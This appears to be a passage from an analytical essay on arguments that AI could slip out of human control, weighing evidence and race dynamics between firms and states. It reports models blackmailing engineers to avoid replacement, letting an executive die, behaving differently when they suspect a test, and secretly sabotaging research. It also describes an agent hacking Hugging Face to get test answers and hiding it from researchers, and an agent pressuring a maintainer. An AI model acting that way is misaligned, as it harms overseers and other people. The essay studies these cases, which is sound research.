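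He is right that the usefulness of power is far from enough to show that an AI would take over. But manipulation requires less ruthlessness than a takeover. Many people who would never rob a bank have lied to keep a job, and an AI might likewise mislead a supervisor about a mistake without being willing to overthrow a government. Premise 4 is therefore much easier to defend in its weaker form, that some systems would sometimes manipulate people for their own ends, than in the form the whole argument needs, that they would continue until people had lost control.

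### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton expects any capable agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He proposes giving AI maternal instincts to counter both. In response to the worry that a superintelligence might remove these instincts, he said most such AI mothers would not want to, "because they don't want us to die", according to Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Bostrom's argument supports this answer, because an agent that wants to keep its goals will also keep its good ones.

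Fei-Fei Li objected on grounds of human dignity. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, favoured building cooperative relationships between people and AI over trying to instil human values in it. LeCun was more sympathetic and called the idea a simplified version of his own. He wants to build systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails, and he listed submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails.

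Maternal care might prevent an AI from harming people, but it would not necessarily keep it from manipulating them, or leave people in charge. Loving mothers often manipulate small children, for instance by pretending that the sweets have run out, and they decide what is good for the child. Hinton himself told an interviewer in 2026 that an AI much smarter than us would often take control simply because "that's the way to get stuff done".

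### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested what models would do if someone threatened to replace them. It gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could in effect either accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

In June, Anthropic reported similar tests of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

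The results fit Russell's argument well. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and Anthropic found almost no blackmail in a comparison version where the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. The models also chose blackmail deliberately. Anthropic's researchers wrote that "they calculated it as the optimal path".

But the researchers had designed the test to strongly favor blackmail. They said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas in a real office a model would have other options, such as objecting to the decision. They also called the scenario with the executive "extremely contrived". The 96% rate therefore applies to one carefully built situation and is almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail people at work.

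Anthropic later investigated the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats rather than tasks in which a model acts on its own. Without relevant training, the model seems to have treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name.

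On this account, the models may have been imitating a scheming machine more than reasoning like the coffee robot. This weakens the tests as evidence that any goal leads to self-preservation, but the engineer would receive the same threat either way.

In one experiment aimed at this cause, training Claude on documents about its intended character and stories of well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing misbehaviour across three tests, including blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the evaluation.

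A perfect score is weaker evidence of good behavior if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

### Models that recognise tests

Reassuring results are also harder to trust because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model could pass the tests it recognises by behaving well only when it suspects a test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit, much more often than earlier models had. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it had written that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the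 time when it had written that it seemed to be a test.

A model that recognizes a test may play along with what it takes to be a story, which can also cast doubt on alarming results. In one scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with its employer's research in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the runs, it said it might be in a test, far more often than most other models did. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion made any difference. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so it may have suspected one in more than 12 runs.

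### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The company was measuring the models' hacking skills and had loosened some of the usual safeguards. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the agent was trying to get the hidden answers to the test.

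Experts disagreed about whether to call the OpenAI model "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the model's behaviour was so far from what OpenAI had intended, but he did not mean that it had developed malicious goals.

Either way, the break-in is evidence for the first part of Russell's argument. The agents' goal was narrow and would have ended with the test, but they attacked another company to pursue it. A limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited means, though Boudry's objection might suggest that it does. Hinton has also said that the agents conspired to hide what they did from the researchers, which would be deception to further their task.

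The break-in is much weaker evidence about influence, because it showed only that agents could get past security barriers. The agent got in through flaws in software, and there is no sign that it wanted lasting power or persuaded anyone to help. Bengio mentioned both dangers when he discussed the incident that September. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he warned that agents might form personal connections with people and persuade them to act in ways that suit the AI.

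### Manipulation outside tests

AI systems have manipulated people on a user's orders outside tests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to write ransom demands designed to frighten each victim. Models released to the public have also manipulated people because training rewarded it. The clearest example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

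Cases of an AI choosing to manipulate people for its own ends are much harder to find. The closest began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then published an article accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an unsuccessful attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

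If the agent decided on this by itself, it fits the last row of the coffee robot's table, because it pressured a person who stood in the way of its goal. But its human operator had instructed it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. According to a follow-up post copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and did not explain why they had kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared. 404 Media also warned that people were overhyping such agents, and that much of the activity on a social network supposedly for AI agents was clearly human.

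The Claude agent that invented an ally on GitHub is a similar case, but it was working on a challenge from a safety test. In both cases, the agent was trying to finish a task a person had given it, and neither shows an AI seeking power for its own purposes. Clumsy attempts like these are the easiest to catch. If an AI adviser steered an official towards a decision that kept the adviser in use, the official might see only ordinary advice. The lack of clear cases is therefore only moderate evidence that there have been none.

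## Competition between firms and between states

Premise 5 is that competition leads firms and states to build and deploy dangerous systems before anyone knows they are safe. The premise doesn't require anyone to be reckless, because a developer can run every test it has and still not know whether a system is safe, especially if the system recognises the tests. Competition affects whether the developer then waits for better tests or goes ahead.

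### A game with two firms

Suppose two AI firms each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing, but there is a 10% risk of a disaster that costs each firm L. If both race, they still earn 5 each, but the risk rises to 12%.

If its rival slows down, a firm gets 5 by slowing down too and 10 − 0.1L by racing, so racing is better if L is below 50. If its rival races, the firm gets −0.1L by slowing down and 5 − 0.12L by racing, so racing is better if L is below 250. Whatever its rival does, a firm therefore does best to race when L is below 50 and to slow down when L is above 250. Between 50 and 250, it does best to match its rival. The table gives one firm's average result for a value of L in each range.

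| L | Both slow down | Only this firm races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 6 | −4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | −10 | −7 |
| 300 | 5 | −20 | −30 | −31 |

When L is 40, both firms race and get 0.2 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Each firm would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so they need a rule that someone enforces. When L is 100, neither firm would gain by breaking the promise if it trusted the other to keep it. If p is the chance that the rival will race, slowing down gives 5(1 − p) − 10p on average and racing gives −7p, so slowing down is better as long as p is below 62.5%. That limit rises from 21% when L is 60 to 94% when L is 200, so firms that think AI is more dangerous need less trust in each other.

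The firms may also disagree about the danger, in which case the less worried firm can draw the other into racing. If one thinks L is 40 and the other thinks it is 100, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, expects to lose 7 by racing and 10 by slowing down, so it races too. Gibbs reports that Christiano described this attitude in the industry as "if I don't do this, someone else will".

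The worried firm's reasoning depends on the second racer adding only two percentage points to the risk. If the second racer raised the risk from 10% to 20%, racing would never be the best choice when L is above 50. Which figure is more realistic depends on the kind of disaster. A second racer may add little if the danger comes from whichever firm first builds something it can't control, but each racer adds its own risk if any careless release could cause a disaster.

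L includes only what the firms themselves would lose. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, but the public could lose far more in a disaster. So even a firm that judges the danger correctly may race when the public would want it to slow down.

### The race model

Real firms can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

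A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choices depend on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each team sets its safety level s at µ/(en). If everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team sets s at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. In both cases, s is capped at 1. For example, with e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets s at 0.3. The second team could then overtake it only by giving up all precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

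When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest. The formulas then give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

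More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does more knowledge. A team that finds out it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety. The risk falls when skill matters more than corner-cutting. With two teams, enmity (e) at 1 and the importance of skill (µ) at 2, the risk rises from 0% to 33% to 42% as the teams know more. If µ is above about 5, with e still at 1, and each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team slightly lowers the risk, because the winner will probably be too skilled to need to cut corners.

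AI firms publish their test scores, so the last column is closest to their situation. The result about knowledge complicates any agreement to slow down, because rivals can hardly check each other's compliance without learning how far each has got. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine trust. Their model also treats safety only as a disadvantage, whereas customers will pay more for an AI system that reliably does what they ask.

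In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race, with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general willingness to take risks. But players whose rival had just made an unsafe move had nearly twice the odds of making one themselves.

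This looks like the matching that the two-firm game predicts in its middle range. The evidence about falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), and the researchers planned neither analysis in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster would hurt the careful rival too.

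### Selection for influence

Competition may affect what AI systems are like as well as how fast firms build them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Selection would then favour any trait that helps a system spread, even one that nobody wanted.

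Some of these traits would give AI influence over people. Suppose two kinds of assistant work equally well, but users come to depend on one of them. At each round of replacement, firms drop 10% of the ordinary assistants and 5% of the ones users depend on. If the two kinds start out equally common, the kind users depend on makes up 63% of the survivors after ten rounds and 94% after fifty. Hendrycks also compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so firms that use it may outcompete firms that don't.

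If this is right, premise 4 can hold even if AI systems don't reason like Russell's coffee robot. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests without understanding why it works, and an AI system could likewise behave selfishly without intending to.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect, while modern systems learn from data in ways their developers only partly understand. Firms accepted this loss of transparency because the newer systems perform better. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so nobody gave up a transparent system that could have done the work of modern ones.

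Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the result of selection depends on who does the selecting. Wild animals evolved to look after themselves, but dog breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle. Developers direct AI in the same way by deciding which models to train, copy and retire, a process Boudry and Friederich call domestication. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since an army could breed AI to kill.

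They also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. However, both industries have strict regulators, and plane crashes are obvious to customers. People who have been flattered or steered by a chatbot often don't notice, and they tend to rate it highly. In that case, customers' preferences favor manipulative chatbots.

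In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers an objection from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers select animals for traits that do not affect how easy the animals are to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs came to play far better than any person without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the people who could switch it off, so it is a poor guide to a system trained on human writing.

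The three critics also point out that many different people now select AI systems. Platforms may want the ones that hold users' attention, and criminals may want the ones that are best at attacking. Boudry answers that such systems would still serve human purposes, such as profit, so any harm would come from people rather than blind evolution. He seems right about evolution, but systems that serve their makers' purposes can still manipulate people, as the companion apps that made users feel guilty for leaving did.

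The history of GPT-4o shows both forces. Its developer restored the model within days of withdrawing it because users were attached to it, as selection for influence would predict, but still retired it six months later.

Both sides agree that "feral" AI, which copies itself without human control, would be dangerous. Boudry thinks it will probably appear at some point, through accident or malice. Each failed attempt to remove it would favour the copies that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one against computer viruses, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders, rather than a catastrophe.

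### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026, the leading American developers began asking for limits on their own industry. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Amodei's was one of them.

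The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's statement of support said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Six weeks later the tone was more urgent. On 12 September, after Amodei had called for a slowdown, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

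In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In October he had attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and Sacks thought it would eventually apply to much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks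 Warns* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and should not set the pace.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some of these proposals better than others. An audit takes a larger share of a small firm's budget than of a large one's, and a fixed threshold covers more firms every year as computing gets cheaper. The waiting period, by contrast, most restricts the firm with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. A firm can also have a selfish reason to want a rule that helps everyone. In the two-firm game with L at 40, both firms would earn far more under a binding rule than in the race.

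### What firms and governments did

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a firm showing restraint. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026), reported that the company cancelled the planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, reportedly showing more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and holding back a product doesn't stop the research behind it.

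Six AI and chip companies also showed some restraint by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that the accord commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

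Gan built an economic model to estimate what a limit on development speed would add. In the model, three developers race from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the shared speed limit that suits the three developers best, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If only one developer slows to that pace, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls only to 57%. Making all three devote five times as much of their computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the risk to 54%.

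Gan set the model's parameters so that developers would race, so the model isn't evidence that they will. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from data. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The rule is also close to a complete halt, because it cuts the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 0.06%. A wait of 60 to 90 days is much milder. But the finding that one firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule is plausible even without the exact numbers.

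Most of the opposing pressure was to go faster or accept fewer conditions. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Trump responded to the developers' September appeal by warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to replace Anthropic, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the same demands.

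The Pentagon dispute is the closest real parallel to the two-firm game, because the firm that held back was punished and its rivals stood to gain. There was financial pressure too. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for a slowdown. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

None of this proves that firms dropped safety checks to beat their rivals, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it. But premise 5 requires only that firms go ahead before anyone knows their systems are safe. Developers who ask for more time to make AI safe while building it faster come close to admitting that they are doing this.

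Christiano argues for slowing down now, by which he means not training bigger and smarter models until the means to slow down later exist. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, too fast for anyone to improvise a way of stopping. Gibbs reports that he said in his November lectures, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough". But an immediate slowdown needs much of the coordination that he says is missing.

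### The United States and China

States face the same choice as the two firms, but no government above them can enforce a rule. Talks between the United States and China in 2026 showed some restraint, but only in words. In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control".

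In the same month, the United States tightened its controls on chips. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such centres abroad to get round limits on imports.

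Amodei had argued for such controls in January. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry in such a critical period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Christiano's fears give another reason for controls. He thinks one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome is that the United States decides AI is too dangerous to continue after an adversary already has the technology.

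In the race model, chip controls could make the leader either more or less careful. The leader's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity between competitors, e. If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. If controls double the lead to 0.4 without changing the enmity, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. If they also double the enmity to 1, the level is 0.4 again. Even if the enmity doesn't change, the leader has to use the extra time for safety instead of for getting further ahead.

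### Races that begin as talk

Describing AI development as a race can make a race more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh among researchers who argue that the language of racing may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. The two-firm game shows how this could happen. With L at 100, a firm that initially sees a 50% chance that its rival will race does best to slow down. If speeches and headlines raise its estimate to 70%, it does best to race, even if the rival had been planning to slow down.

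Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, but the United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets expanded their own arsenal in response.

This objection is stronger for states than for firms. AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors, and would do so even if nobody called it a race. The number of competitors also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement among a small number of firms and two governments might address most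 of the danger for some years.

### Shared interests and the security dilemma

Rivals can also share an interest in safety. An AI that escaped human control would threaten China as much as the United States, and if both governments thought the loss was large enough, each would slow down whatever the other did. They could also share safety research without giving up any lead. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing makes such cooperation much harder and encourages secrecy. Shared research might also deliver less than its full benefit, because in Gan's model developers respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels about 26% to 34% of the gain.

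A shared interest is of limited use to governments that don't trust each other, and the steps each takes to protect itself can destroy what trust there is. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. One state arms itself for defence, its neighbour can't be sure of the motive and arms too, and the first then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The US government may see chip controls as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival's army, while the Chinese government may see them as an attempt to hold China back, and as a reason to build its own chips and trust American proposals less.

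Arguments for staying ahead of China often leave out the security dilemma. In his January essay, for example, Amodei stresses that China is an autocracy with a surveillance state but doesn't discuss the dilemma. Autocracy is a good reason to fear for people living in China, but the danger to other countries depends on whether China's government would use AI against them, which needs separate evidence.

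In a security dilemma, a rival's arming is weak evidence of its intentions, since a frightened state and an aggressive one may do the same things. But some states do arm in order to attack, and a government that slowed down alone could be making a terrible mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union never resolved their doubts about each other, but in 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers that each side could count by satellite. The biggest data centres are also hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show what is running inside them.

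## Objections to the argument as a whole

A critic can find each of the five premises plausible and still reject the conclusion. For instance, it may be unlikely that all five are true, or AI may be more like other technologies than the premises imply.

### Multiplying the premises

If the argument depends on five independent premises, its conclusion is improbable even when each premise is 80% likely, because the chance that all five are true is about 33%. If each premise is 50% likely, that chance falls to about 3%.

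In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind. He estimated the probability that by 2070 misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

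| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
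| Such a loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact number. The lowest and highest figures he found reasonable for each premise gave overall estimates ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

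The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021, since firms already sell AI agents that make plans and are competing to build better ones. Setting only these two to 100% raises the total to just about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people would stop the unsafe ones in time. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, rated Carlsmith's first three premises as more likely than he had and the last three as much less likely. They put the chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into a permanent loss of power at 5%, and the chance that all the premises are true at 1%.

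Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he accuses Carlsmith of the "multi-stage fallacy". People like to sound moderate about each step, and giving every step about 50% yields about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Soares's own figures multiply to about 69% for the six premises and 77% for a three-premise version, so his answer also depends somewhat on how he divides the argument.

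Dividing an argument into many steps can also make disaster look likely. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, gives the example of someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Multiplying those chances implies a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century, even though the person only picked a reassuring number for each year.

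The fallacy is easiest to commit when the premises have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to improve quickly or slowly, and that each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true if it improves quickly and a 10% chance if it improves slowly. Each premise taken alone then has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is about 30%, but multiplying the five 50% chances together gives only about 3%. Multiplying them fails because the first premise, if true, is evidence of fast progress. Someone who allowed for this would give the second premise an 82% chance if the first were true, and each later premise about 90% if all the earlier ones were true.

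The five premises in this argument probably fall somewhere between those extremes. Fast progress would widen AI's lead over people and leave less time for safety tests, which makes premises 1, 2 and 5 more likely to be true together. It would have less effect on whether an AI would want to manipulate anyone. Carlsmith similarly said in his replies to Soares that the difficulty of making AI safe seems to have little to do with when it arrives.

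Soares and Harms also object that multiplying the probabilities of one set of premises leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For the argument here, those include hacking and misuse by a dictator. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound, but would add only a percentage point or two for other ways misaligned AI might seize power. A low product is therefore a good reason to doubt one particular scenario but a weaker reason to feel safe, and it may be no reason to feel safe if the stakes are high enough. Harms was answering a philosophy blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got 2.6%. The blogger called himself an optimist, but thought that figure made a person more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car crash.

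### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the outlook behind the argument. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a powerful tool whose effects depend on what people do with it, and that treating it as a new species is a mistake. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled what they were arguing against.

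Some critics mainly argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that society changes long after a capable model is built. A firm must first turn the model into a product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time, which a more capable model cannot shorten. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the delay in modernising it is enormously costly.

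Narayanan and Kapoor also think people exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Most doctors say in surveys that they use AI, but this includes tasks such as typing up dictated notes. In one such survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

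On safety, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI's power are outside it, in its permissions, in audits and in the law, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their argument therefore doesn't require AI to stop getting more capable. The title of Narayanan's interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), comes close to flatly denying premise 2.

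Their position on self-improving AI has become more cautious. In the guide they said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain, though a footnote admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. Their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers by frontier agents. They now call resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, the most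 neglected defence against AI risks.

Several events of 2026 fit the critics' view. OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in safety tests, so people still decided whether a capable system reached its users. The chatbot that secretly argued about basic income had little effect in ordinary use.

Other events fit badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption offers protection. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could use the system. The acceleration that METR measured also took place inside an AI company. AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else and do not have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor could count this internal use as deployment, but then slow adoption would offer little protection inside the companies that have the most capable systems.

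Slow adoption also protects people less from AI influence than from most other dangers. A hospital would need years to let an AI run its computer network, but its night manager can already read a message from one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Someone who agrees with them about jobs can still worry about what AI advisers are telling a few officials.

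### Loss of control without a scheming AI

Control could also pass to AI without any system planning to take it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligence acts suddenly and overwhelmingly, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

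In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each, even if no single advance in AI is dramatic and no system is hostile. A government that depends on human clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI did the clerical work and the fighting, and AI-run firms paid most of the taxes, the government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and describes one version, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities.

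People can give up control to AI gradually, without any single step looking like a surrender. If an office hands a tenth of its remaining decisions to AI each year to save money, its staff will make only about 35% of the decisions after ten years. They may find it hard to take the rest back because the people who knew how to make those decisions have retired.

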